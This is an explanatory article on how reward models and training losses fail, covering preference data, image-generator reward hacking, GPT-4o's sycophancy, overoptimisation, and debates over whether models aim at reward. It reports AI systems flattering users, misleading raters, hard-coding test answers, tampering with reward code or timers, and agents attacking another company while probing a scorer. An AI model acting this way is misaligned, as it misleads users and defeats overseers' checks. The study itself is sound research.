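This method discards how strongly people feel. Raters often record it, for example on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The size of the reward difference then depends on how many raters agree. Suppose 95% of raters choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, but only 60% choose an answer with the right dose of a medicine over one with a dangerous dose, because the others don't know the right dose. The reward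 model would learn to penalize the spelling mistake about seven times as much as the dangerous dose.

It also discards the raters' reasons. One rater may choose a long answer because it is correct, and another because it looks thorough, but both produce the same label. If correct answers in the data are usually longer, the reward model may learn to reward length. Lambert points out that a single number has to cover helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as any influence from the rater's culture or the screen layout.

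Disagreement between raters disappears too. If half of them always want short answers and half always want long ones, the best difference is 0, the same as if nobody cared about length. Some patterns of disagreement don't fit the formula at all. Suppose three people rank a photo, a painting and a cartoon of the same scene:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Photo | Painting | Cartoon |
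| Ben | Painting | Cartoon | Photo |
| Cleo | Cartoon | Photo | Painting |

Two of the three raters choose the photo over the painting, two choose the painting over the cartoon, and two choose the cartoon over the photo. To match these votes, each picture would need a higher reward than the next in the cycle, which is impossible. The loss is lowest when all three pictures get the same reward, even though every rater has a clear favourite.

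A further problem is that developers train and test a reward model on how accurately it predicts choices between existing outputs, but use it to produce new ones. Lambert calls this "objective mismatch" and describes the reward model's accuracy as "a proxy for a proxy".

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same choices without a separate reward model. In *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2025) class DPO and a version for diffusion models as offline methods because they learn from pairs collected beforehand. The reward for an answer is β · ln(new probability / old probability), where the old probability comes from the starting model and β is a constant. Training puts these rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected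 one creates a reward difference of 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.14. Since DPO uses the same labels and formula, it loses the same information about strength, reasons and disagreement.

### Image rewards that miss damaged pictures

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator, Janus-Pro, on several rewards and tracked other scores during training. These rewards included HPS, a network trained on human choices that mostly reflects how attractive a picture is. GDino used an object detector to check for the objects in the prompt, and ORM used a vision-language model to judge whether the picture fitted the prompt. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps.

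Each reward mainly improved its own kind of score. Training on GDino or ORM raised that reward but lowered HPS and two other measures of quality. Training on HPS raised HPS and an aesthetic score but lowered the scores for matching the prompt. The HPS-trained model generated vivid, oversaturated pictures, and its scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. The models trained on GDino or ORM produced simpler scenes with the requested objects in the middle.

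Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar trade-off in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* when they trained only on the caption-matching CLIP score. After 400 steps, the score had risen by 7.3%, but two measures of human preference had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%.

The pictures often contained artefacts under every reward Hong and colleagues tried, including HPS and GDino combined. Tennis rackets were bent into impossible shapes, people had extra limbs, and one human body had the head of a bear. To find out why training didn't remove such errors, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair had the same prompt, but people had judged only one to be free of artefacts. The table shows how often each reward gave the clean picture the higher score.

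| Reward | Clean picture higher | Equal | Damaged picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward (the proposed remedy) | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did about as well as chance, although it predicted people's choices correctly 73% of the time when Ba and colleagues tested it on two other collections of pictures. A reward model can therefore be fairly accurate on ordinary choices but useless for detecting a flaw that matters to viewers. GDino and ORM usually gave both pictures the same score, probably because a bent tennis racket is still recognisable as a tennis racket.

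ArtifactReward uses a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to answer whether a picture contains artefacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Hong and colleagues improved the question without retraining the model. A program repeatedly rewrote the question, using examples the model had got wrong, and kept the versions that best separated clean from damaged pictures. The final question lists problems such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism. The process needed only about 200 labelled pictures. If any of them were also among the test pairs, the test result of 161 out of 202 is too high.

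The researchers then added ArtifactReward to the other rewards during training. The table shows how Janus-Pro models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates pictures. Higher scores are better.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
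| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS + GDino | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS + GDino + ArtifactReward | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training on HPS alone made the small model's pictures more realistic but the large model's less realistic. Even a poor reward may help a weak generator because it has so much room for improvement, whereas a better generator has more realism to lose. ArtifactReward raised realism in every case but lowered aesthetics, a drop the researchers attribute to less exaggerated colour.

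No people rated these results. Since GPT-4o and the model behind ArtifactReward are both vision-language models, they may fail to detect some of the same artefacts. The gains were smaller on a second benchmark, which also uses AI judges. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS and GDino raised the score for the pictures' appearance from only 0.448 to 0.449.

Long training can also change what a picture shows. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built a reward model from a diffusion model and trained it on about 800,000 human comparisons. When they used it to train an image generator, pictures from step 780 contained people that the prompts hadn't mentioned. The style had also drifted towards anime unless the prompt asked for realism. They noticed that the reward model tended to score pictures with people higher. Perhaps such pictures had won more often in the comparisons,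 but that preference doesn't apply when someone asks for an empty beach.

### Flattering and misleading answers

Language models can earn high rewards by telling people what they want to hear. This is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as exploiting quirks in human evaluators instead of improving the responses.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

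In a passage that Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes from the same account, OpenAI explains that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the two rewards rate a frank answer and a flattering one as follows (the numbers are invented):

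| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total at 80% / 20% | Total at 50% / 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training favours the frank answer when the thumbs reward has a weight of 20% and the flattering one when the weight is above 37.5%, even though neither reward has changed.

A thumbs-up records how a user feels on reading one reply. The same user might rank the answers differently a year later, after losing money on the plan. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), acknowledges that the update focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI also noted that one default personality can't suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

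According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, offline evaluations before the release missed the problem, though some testers felt that the model was slightly "off". OpenAI went ahead because of good results from A/B tests, which compare how users react to two versions. Those tests had much the same weakness as the thumbs reward, because they also measured whether users liked the answers at the time.

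*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a controlled experiment in which people had a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. The experiment compared answers from before and after training on human feedback. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on questions about long texts and 18 points more often on programming tasks, although nobody had told the model to mislead them. When raters can't check an answer properly, a reward based on their approval favours errors that are hard to spot.

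### Why more training can make things worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation using a large reward model in place of human raters, because having people rate every version would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the score from the smaller reward model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose and then fell.

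They described the large model's reward with two formulas. The first applies when software generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, and the second to reinforcement learning:

best of several answers: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The variable d measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's outputs. If each of those outputs has become ten times as likely, the divergence is ln 10 = 2.3 and d is about 1.5. α sets the early benefit, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the benefit of choosing the best of several answers peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls back to 0 at d = 5. Results in real use may be worse than these curves predict, since the large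 reward model was more consistent than human raters are.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that does well on test data can still cause this kind of failure. A sufficiently low error on test data guarantees a good result, but for any fixed level of error, there are realistic datasets on which a reward model reaches that level and training with that reward model still produces a bad model. The main reason is that training changes which outputs are common.

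Suppose a chatbot invents a source in one answer out of 1,000. The reward model gives these answers a reward of 5, although they deserve 0, and correctly gives all others 1. The reward model is wrong about only 0.1% of the chatbot's answers, but reinforcement learning would make the chatbot invent a source in every answer.

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant λ times the KL divergence, to keep the model close to its starting point. The best possible model then gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(reward / λ). In the example, this gives:

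| λ | Answers with invented sources |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.7% |

Even the strongest of these penalties leaves invented sources seven times as common as before. It would also limit a real improvement. If one answer in 1,000 were brilliant and deserved its reward of 5, such answers would still make up only 0.7% of the total at λ = 2. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist with such penalties in general.

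### What the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a general model of proxy failure in 2020. In their model, the true value of an outcome depends on several features, but the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another. If optimisation converges to the highest possible proxy value, every feature the proxy omits ends up at its minimum, because reducing an omitted feature that was still above its minimum would free resources to raise the proxy further.

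Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates this with two features, x and y, which could stand for how pleasant and how accurate a chatbot's answers are. The true value is x + y, and the proxy is x. Neither feature can go below 0, and together they must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best outcome is x = y = 3.32, with a true value of 6.64. Maximizing the proxy gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a true value of only 4.25.

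Whether this makes things worse depends on the starting point. The table shows what happens from two starting points as x rises, assuming y falls only when the limit forces it to.

| Proxy (x) | True value, starting at (3, 3) | True value, starting at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 3.58 | 6.58 | 5.58 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

When optimisation starts at (3, 3), the true value rises at first, then falls well below its starting value. From (2, 2), it also falls after peaking, but full optimisation still leaves it slightly above its starting value of 4. A crude reward might therefore improve a poor chatbot but make a good chatbot much worse, much as HPS seemed to help the smaller Janus-Pro and harm the larger one.

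Neth uses the second case to criticise Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's claim that over-optimisation is guaranteed under a condition they call compactness, which roughly means that no feature can keep changing forever without breaking the resource limit or making the outcome too bad. Neth's example meets this condition, but starting at (2, 2) still ends with a higher true value. The theorem shows only that the true value would fall if a neglected feature could drop low enough, and here y can't go below 0.

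He also argues that compactness excludes too much, because it rules out any measure of value with a worst possible level. Suppose the true value is 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. It ranks outcomes in the same order as before, so starting at (3, 3) is still harmful, but compactness no longer holds.

Neth proposes a different condition, "actual balance", under which maximising the proxy always ends in a loss. It requires that some feature the proxy leaves out starts above its minimum, and that every possible outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. The point (3, 3) meets this condition because no outcome with y = 0 has a value above 4.25, but the point (2, 2) does not.

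His argument concerns only where optimisation ends, so a developer can't use it to predict whether the peak comes after 100 steps or 100,000. He also assumes that the optimiser can reach any outcome within the limit, while real training may stall long before that. Before training, though, developers can check whether the current model already does well on something the reward ignores, such as accuracy. If it does, his argument gives them more reason to stop early.

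### Choosing a remedy

Early stopping works if developers can tell when the true value starts to fall. Neth considers early stopping plausible, but notes that the fall may be hard to detect or may come late. Developers can track the score from a second reward model that isn't used in training. Liu and colleagues did this with PickScore, which at first rose along with their training reward, then stalled or declined in longer runs. This suggests that a second model can give a useful warning. But PickScore also learned from people's choices between generated pictures, so it may miss the same flaws as the training reward.

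A penalty for moving away from the starting model mainly delays reward hacking. Liu and colleagues saw this delay with a KL penalty, with limits on the size of each update, and with continued training on the original loss. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier. It didn't improve the true reward at a given distance from the starting model, though they cautioned that this might depend on their settings. A penalty is still convenient because it limits the damage if nobody is monitoring the run.

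The evidence for using several rewards is stronger, but the choice of rewards matters. HPS and GDino together gave steadier improvements than either alone, yet the artefacts remained because neither reward detected them. ArtifactReward helped because it covered a known gap. By contrast, adding a reward in the GPT-4o update made the model worse.

Ba and colleagues argue that the usual weighted sum of rewards has another fault, because it pushes every prompt towards the same high target. A faithful picture of a grey wall can't score as high as one of a coral reef, so further training on it may reward bright colours or other additions that nobody asked for. Their method generates many pictures for each prompt and keeps those that no other picture beats on all rewards at once. Training then moves weaker pictures towards these, which gives each prompt its own target. If a vision-language model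 detects early signs of damage from one of the less reliable rewards, the software drops that reward and returns to an earlier version of the generator.

People chose this method's pictures in nearly 80% of comparisons, which is better evidence than an AI judge's score. But only 17% of the pictures scored higher than the original generator's on all four rewards, and 48% did on two. The average reward can rise even when some pictures get worse, for example if nine pictures each gain 0.1 and one loses 0.5.

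Fresh human checks are the only one of these remedies that measures people's preferences directly, but they are slow and expensive. Lambert estimates that a typical contract for human preference data costs about $500,000 and that much of the early work is thrown away. But checking a few saved versions of a model costs far less than collecting training data. With 400 comparisons per version, a drop in the win rate from 60% to 50% would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

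The sycophancy episode and the experiment by Wen and colleagues show that asking people which answer they like isn't enough. Raters also need time and the means to check facts, and some questions should cover what the reward leaves out. Raters could count the fingers in a picture, look up a cited source, or say a week later whether they are glad they took the chatbot's advice. If the results of these checks get worse while the reward rises, developers should go back to an earlier version, even if users still give the new one a thumbs-up.

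## Saying what training rewarded without assuming a preference

When a reward rises while people's ratings fall, developers often conclude that the reward didn't capture what they wanted. The phrase "the loss captures what we want", and its counterpart for rewards, can make any of three claims:

- The outputs with the best scores are ones that people prefer.
- Training will produce a model that gives such outputs for new inputs.
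- The trained model itself aims at such outputs.

Claims about what training rewarded, what a model does and what, if anything, it aims for need different evidence. An engineer building a pedestrian detector can test the first kind before any training, by reading the scoring formula and the annotations and scoring a few hand-drawn boxes. To find out what the detector does on new photographs, she has to train it and test it on streets, cameras and weather that weren't in the training data. Claims about aims are the hardest to test. They require a situation in which a good score and the result people want call for different behaviour, and a system capable enough that attributing an aim to it predicts behaviour that its earlier outputs don't.

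Any of these claims can be false while another is true. The mAP reward in *VLM-R1* gave the full score to answers that included invented objects, so the claim about scores was false before training began. A loss can be lowest for the right outputs and still produce a model that fails on a new kind of photograph. We can show that a detector draws good boxes without settling what it aims at.

### The case for calling a loss a preference

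In decision theory, a loss is a utility with the sign reversed. If a shopkeeper values one outcome at 5 and another at 2, the outcomes' losses are −5 and −2, and choosing the lowest expected loss is the same as choosing the highest expected utility. The hospital that considered a missed case of pneumonia as bad as 99 false alarms had a preference in this sense, and the weighted loss used the same 99-to-1 ratio.

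In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) retells the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. Van Roy describes the wish as an inaccurate specification of the king's preferences and calls the result reward hacking. On this view, reward hacking comes from stating a preference inaccurately, and a more accurate statement should prevent it.

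This account fits a decision rule better than a training loss, because a training loss also affects what the network learns.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's reward system as a guide to future AI, has defended a narrower version of the claim that a reward represents the programmer's intention. He was responding to Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who would stop describing rewards this way. Suppose a programmer writes a reward to get a system that does X, and the system does something else. Either the reward was sometimes high for the wrong behaviour, or it was right every time and the system still learned the wrong thing. Byrnes thinks it fair to say that a reward represents the programmer's intention if it is rarely or never high for the wrong behaviour. The training conditions may still need to change, but a reward that sometimes favoured the wrong behaviour would only make the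 problem worse.

Anyone who asked his question would have found the fault in an experiment from *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A vision-language model with 2 billion parameters answered questions about charts, and the reward depended only on the format of the answers. The formula shows that a wrong answer in the right format received the same reward as a correct one. The reward grew by a factor of 4.7 and accuracy by a factor of 1.1. When the reward also depended on whether the answer was correct, accuracy rose more than four times as much for each unit of reward.

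Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argues that the loss can help predict a model's behaviour. Given enough time, gradient descent tends to correct behaviour that gets a high loss. If it finds a model with a low loss across a broad range of situations, that is some reason to expect a low loss in others. Christiano treats this as a presumption that evidence about a particular model can overturn.

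*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) supports the presumption when the reward is accurate. The researchers trained a model to explain artificial decisions by citing the features that determined them, so that a program could check each explanation exactly. On cases it hadn't seen, the model scored 0.731 after imitating examples, then 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs of 150 further steps with the exact reward. Two runs are few, but the improvement in both extended well beyond the training cases.

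Less complete rewards produced worse results. One depended only on whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and the model learned to pad its explanations. In one example, it cited eight features when three were enough. Another reward depended only on the outcome and gave no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps, presumably because the answers being compared usually earned the same reward. The model's score on the exact measure ended at 0.714, slightly below where it had started. Looking for wrong answers with high rewards, as Byrnes suggests, would expose the padding but could easily miss a reward that rarely distinguishes between answers.

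### A loss as a tool for changing a network

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner separates four uses of the word "loss": the calculation a computer performs during training, the mathematical function behind that calculation, a supposed match between the function and a goal, and a model that cares about getting a low loss. He would keep using the word for the calculation and the function, but not for a match with a goal. He argues that anyone who says a model cares about its loss should explain what it cares about, because keeping a number in the computer's memory low is a different aim from making accurate predictions.

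During training, the gradients of a loss change the network's parameters. After training, the model usually runs without the loss. A detector in a car has no annotated boxes to compare with the boxes it predicts, so it can't calculate 1 − IoU, let alone lower it.

Turner compares a loss to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it's used to carve. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws for their own sake, but the treat makes the next stage easier to teach. Similarly, Strafforello and colleagues got detectors to draw larger boxes by using a loss that still gave the tight box the best score.

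Much writing on AI safety instead divides the problem into outer alignment, which means matching the loss to the designers' goal, and inner alignment, which means matching the trained model's goal to the loss. These correspond roughly to the claims about scores and aims. Christiano has described a plan that first finds an objective that captures what people want well enough, then builds a system that pursues only that objective.

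Turner objects that a system which pursued such an objective would need the objective to be almost perfect. Suppose developers want a system that produces diamonds, and they train it to seek high ratings from a judge who estimates how many diamonds each plan will yield. If the system pursues only a high rating, a plan that fools the judge works as well as one that yields diamonds, and a capable system would look for plans that fool the judge. The judge would therefore have to be right about every plan the system could think of. Turner knows of no real-world task for which anyone has found an objective that good. He adds that people learn their values with the help of the brain's reward system but don't simply pursue its signals, as when a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his friends.

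*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes the corresponding argument about reinforcement learning. Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led to the reward, which probably includes recognising rubbish and carrying it. The robot may later work out what the button does, but training hasn't strengthened any habit of trying to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize it.

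Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in each of 1,000 training rooms. A robot that heads for the goal, one that heads for red objects and one that acts to get reward can all earn 1,000. In a room with a blue goal and a red chair, however, the one that heads for red objects would go to the chair.

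Christiano disagreed in a comment on the essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to beat one of trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favour the first policy. Lukas Finnveden added that this is more plausible when reward and task differ slightly all the time, as they do with human raters. Suppose raters give correct answers 0.90 on average, and correct answers with a compliment 0.92. A model that predicts the raters' reactions can get 0.02 more per answer than one that only tries to be correct.

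Byrnes replied that such an advantage needn't decide the outcome, since other parts of training can favour a policy with a slightly lower reward. A system might come to value the task, the reward or both, and he thinks it is hard to predict which. He would soften Turner's claim from "won't try to maximise reward" to "won't necessarily". The researcher Richard Ngo agreed with part of Turner's argument but thought Turner had stated it far too strongly and had overestimated how many people were making the mistake.

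Turner later limited the essay to methods such as REINFORCE, which Pinto and colleagues used. These methods adjust a policy directly, without a model that predicts the consequences of actions. Even the stronger reading of his argument doesn't affect the claim about scores, because an engineer can check what scores highest under a formula without a theory of what the detector values.

### Identical training, different behaviour

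If the loss and the data fully determined a model's behaviour, copies trained the same way would respond alike to new inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random starting parameters. It also tested 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on far more images. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

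| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in varied settings) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but the spread in their accuracy was 24 times as large on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on altered ones, so an engineer who used ImageNet scores to pick a copy for a camera with a blurred lens would have been choosing almost at random.

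Average accuracy also doesn't show how often two models label the same picture differently. Two copies of ResNet-50 did so for 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet, although their overall accuracy hardly differed.

D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that many different models do equally well on data like the training data, so chance can determine which cue a model uses. They distinguish it from cases where the data favour the wrong cue. For example, a network trained to recognise skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped to predict the doctors' diagnoses, so retraining from a new starting point would probably produce the same fault.

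The same thing happened in models closer to practical use. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, all trained with the same procedure, varied more on photographs from a type of camera they hadn't seen than on the standard test set. Two of the copies were calibrated almost identically on the four familiar types of camera but quite differently on the new one. A clinic with the new camera might therefore need a different threshold for each copy.

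The researchers also made 100 versions of the language model BERT by varying the random choices in pretraining and fine-tuning, and tested how well they identified whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. But in sentences about people's jobs, the models relied on gender stereotypes to different degrees. The correlation between their gender associations for each job and the actual share of women in it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A user who wanted "she" to refer to the surgeon as readily as to the nurse would clearly prefer some versions to others, but all of them scored almost the same on the ordinary test.

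Changing the training pictures has an even larger effect. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a picture that had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The network gave its highest probability, 63.9%, to "Indian elephant". The same network design learned to rely on shape instead when trained on a version of ImageNet with altered styles.

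Cross-entropy loss on ordinary photographs doesn't show whether training rewarded recognising a cat's outline or its fur, because nearly every cat in them has both. If one network recognises the outline and another the fur, and each gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, both have a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105. The loss differs only if the data include pictures in which the outline and the fur don't match.

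None of this refutes Christiano's presumption. For most of the altered photographs, the spread between copies was less than one percentage point, and D'Amour and colleagues chose tests that were likely to expose differences. But a low loss on one set of photographs is weak evidence of which cues a model uses if those cues always appear together in those photographs. An engineer who needs a detector to recognise people by their shape has to include training examples where shape and clothing conflict, or at least test on some.

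### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found unwanted behaviour even on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a language model, programming tasks that each came with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A test for a function that finds the smallest of three numbers might require the answer 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass that test only by treating those inputs as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

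In one experiment, researchers told a model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases, and it wrote them in 28% of its answers. They then sampled ten answers per problem, discarded the hacks, and kept 146 honest answers. They trained one copy of the model on these answers with the original instruction in the prompt, and another without it. They call removing the instruction "re-contextualization".

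The copy that saw the instruction during training hacked less than before, but the other copy hacked significantly more, even though none of the programs it had learned to imitate contained a hack.

The likely reason is that each answer also contained the model's reasoning. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning texts, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In some, it considered a special case before settling on the correct program. Training on the whole answer taught the model to reproduce this reasoning as well.

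The prompt used in training affects how much the model learns from a sentence. Suppose the model gives the sentence "I must make sure every test passes" a probability of 0.5 when the instruction is present and 0.05 when it is absent. The loss on that sentence is 0.69 with the instruction and 3.00 without it, so training without the instruction does far more to make such thoughts common. Training on the honest program at the end has less effect, because the model would often have written one anyway. A reader of the post suggested a similar explanation.

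"Perfect labels" therefore describes only the programs. The loss also covered the reasoning, so a developer who listed everything it covered would have had a reason to inspect the reasoning too. The result is compatible with Christiano's presumption. The model may well have reached a low loss on new answers of the same kind, including their reasoning, but Azarbal and colleagues measured how often it hacked rather than this loss.

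Undetected hacks in the training data are another possible explanation. *Countdown-Code*, which lets models either solve arithmetic problems or tamper with the program that checks their answers, found that as little as 1% of hacking examples in fine-tuning data could teach the behaviour. In a set of 146 answers, that would be one or two. Azarbal and colleagues used another language model to detect hacks, then removed by hand two or three that it had missed. But any that remained would have been in both copies' training data, and one copy hacked less after training. The researchers also saw the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where identifying hacks didn't require a judge.

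Results with other models depended on how often they hacked before this training. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on the same honest answers without the instruction, it hacked more than before. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often, hacked less. Each model still hacked more than a copy trained with the instruction. A model that usually cheats may learn more from honest examples, while one that rarely cheats may mainly pick up the talk about tests.

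The experiment used one kind of programming task and a small dataset. No run trained on the programs without the reasoning, which would show how much of the effect came from the reasoning. The researchers say that removing an instruction in this way is almost certainly not why leading commercial models hack.

Turner, who supervised the project, thinks it supports his view that training strengthens both an answer and whatever produces it. A commenter objected that it supports only the weaker claim that training made a written line of reasoning more likely, since the calculations inside the network that produced the text could have changed in some other way.

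### Whether a model can aim at its score

Turner's critics have stronger evidence from language models that cheat on tests without any such experiment. Turner responds in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that the term "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. A model may try to increase the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it. Or it may find an unintended way to produce an output that scores well, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test answers. He thinks almost all the observed cases are of the second kind, which his 2022 essay didn't rule out.

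As evidence, he cites Anthropic's experiment *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards changing its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. This suggests that Claude rarely went from gaming a task to altering the reward in that setting. It doesn't show what Claude was aiming at in the other trials, because a model aiming at reward might also have missed the opportunity or learned to avoid tampering.

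Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He had argued that a system would form other habits long before it understood what reward was, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Language models, however, learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins.

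We can't tell whether a model wants reward just from what it writes about its motives. If it writes "To get a higher reward, I should do X", it might be expressing an aim, but it might also be loosely saying "to do this well" or repeating a phrase it picked up from texts about AI.

Some commenters accept Turner's distinction but doubt that it matters much. One argues that OpenAI's model o3 seems to want to "solve the task" in some programming settings, where "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what the user intended, and may include tampering with the tests. Another sees little practical difference between gaming a task and seeking reward unless the model can change the reward directly in the computer's memory. Others reply that a model that really sought reward would require different precautions, such as stronger protection for the reward program.

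The two are also hard to tell apart. A commenter mentions a model that was supposed to make a program run faster but instead overwrote the timer to report zero seconds, leaving the program slow. If the timer is part of the reward function, the model tampered with its reward. If the timer only supplies information to the reward function, as a camera might, the model falsified that information.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents which attacked another company during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand the evaluation's scorer. Such cases make it harder to dismiss all talk of aims as figurative. If an agent searches for information about its scorer and changes its plans when it finds some, describing it as trying to learn how it will be scored helps people predict what it will do next. In that case, they should protect the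 scorer and check the agent's work by other means.

But that description doesn't support the claim that the loss captures what people want. An agent that aims at a high score will do what people want only as far as the score matches their preferences, and it may find mismatches that a less capable system would miss. The same evidence also has little bearing on a box detector, which returns boxes for a photograph and can't investigate how researchers will score them.

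### Rewriting two descriptions

A more useful description states what the training scored, on which data, and what people observed afterwards. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* notes that, on one common definition, people can't identify reward hacking from a model's behaviour alone, because they also need to know which reward the model was trained on and what the developers wanted.

The observations have to come from outside the training run. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that when an automatic checker decides which answers to reward and is the only source of information about correctness, even a complete record of the prompts, answers, rewards and gradients isn't enough to identify which rewarded answers were correct. If the checker accepts 100 answers and 10 of them are wrong, the record contains 100 rewards of 1, and someone has to check the answers by another method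 to find the 10.

Take the description "the detector wants tight boxes". For the Faster R-CNN detector that Strafforello and colleagues studied, one could write instead:

Engineers trained the detector on COCO with a position loss that is lowest when each box matches the annotated one. On COCO photographs, the detector's boxes were too large about as often as they were too small.

The longer version makes clear that the tight boxes came from the annotations and that the detector didn't consistently reproduce them. It also leaves open how the detector would behave on X-rays or images from a different camera.

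"The model prefers beautiful images" needs more correction. Hong and colleagues' experiment with the image generator Janus-Pro supports this description:

Researchers trained the generator to get higher scores from HPS, a network trained on people's choices between pictures. The generator's pictures then received higher HPS and aesthetic scores, but matched their prompts less well. They were vivid and oversaturated, and often contained errors such as extra limbs.

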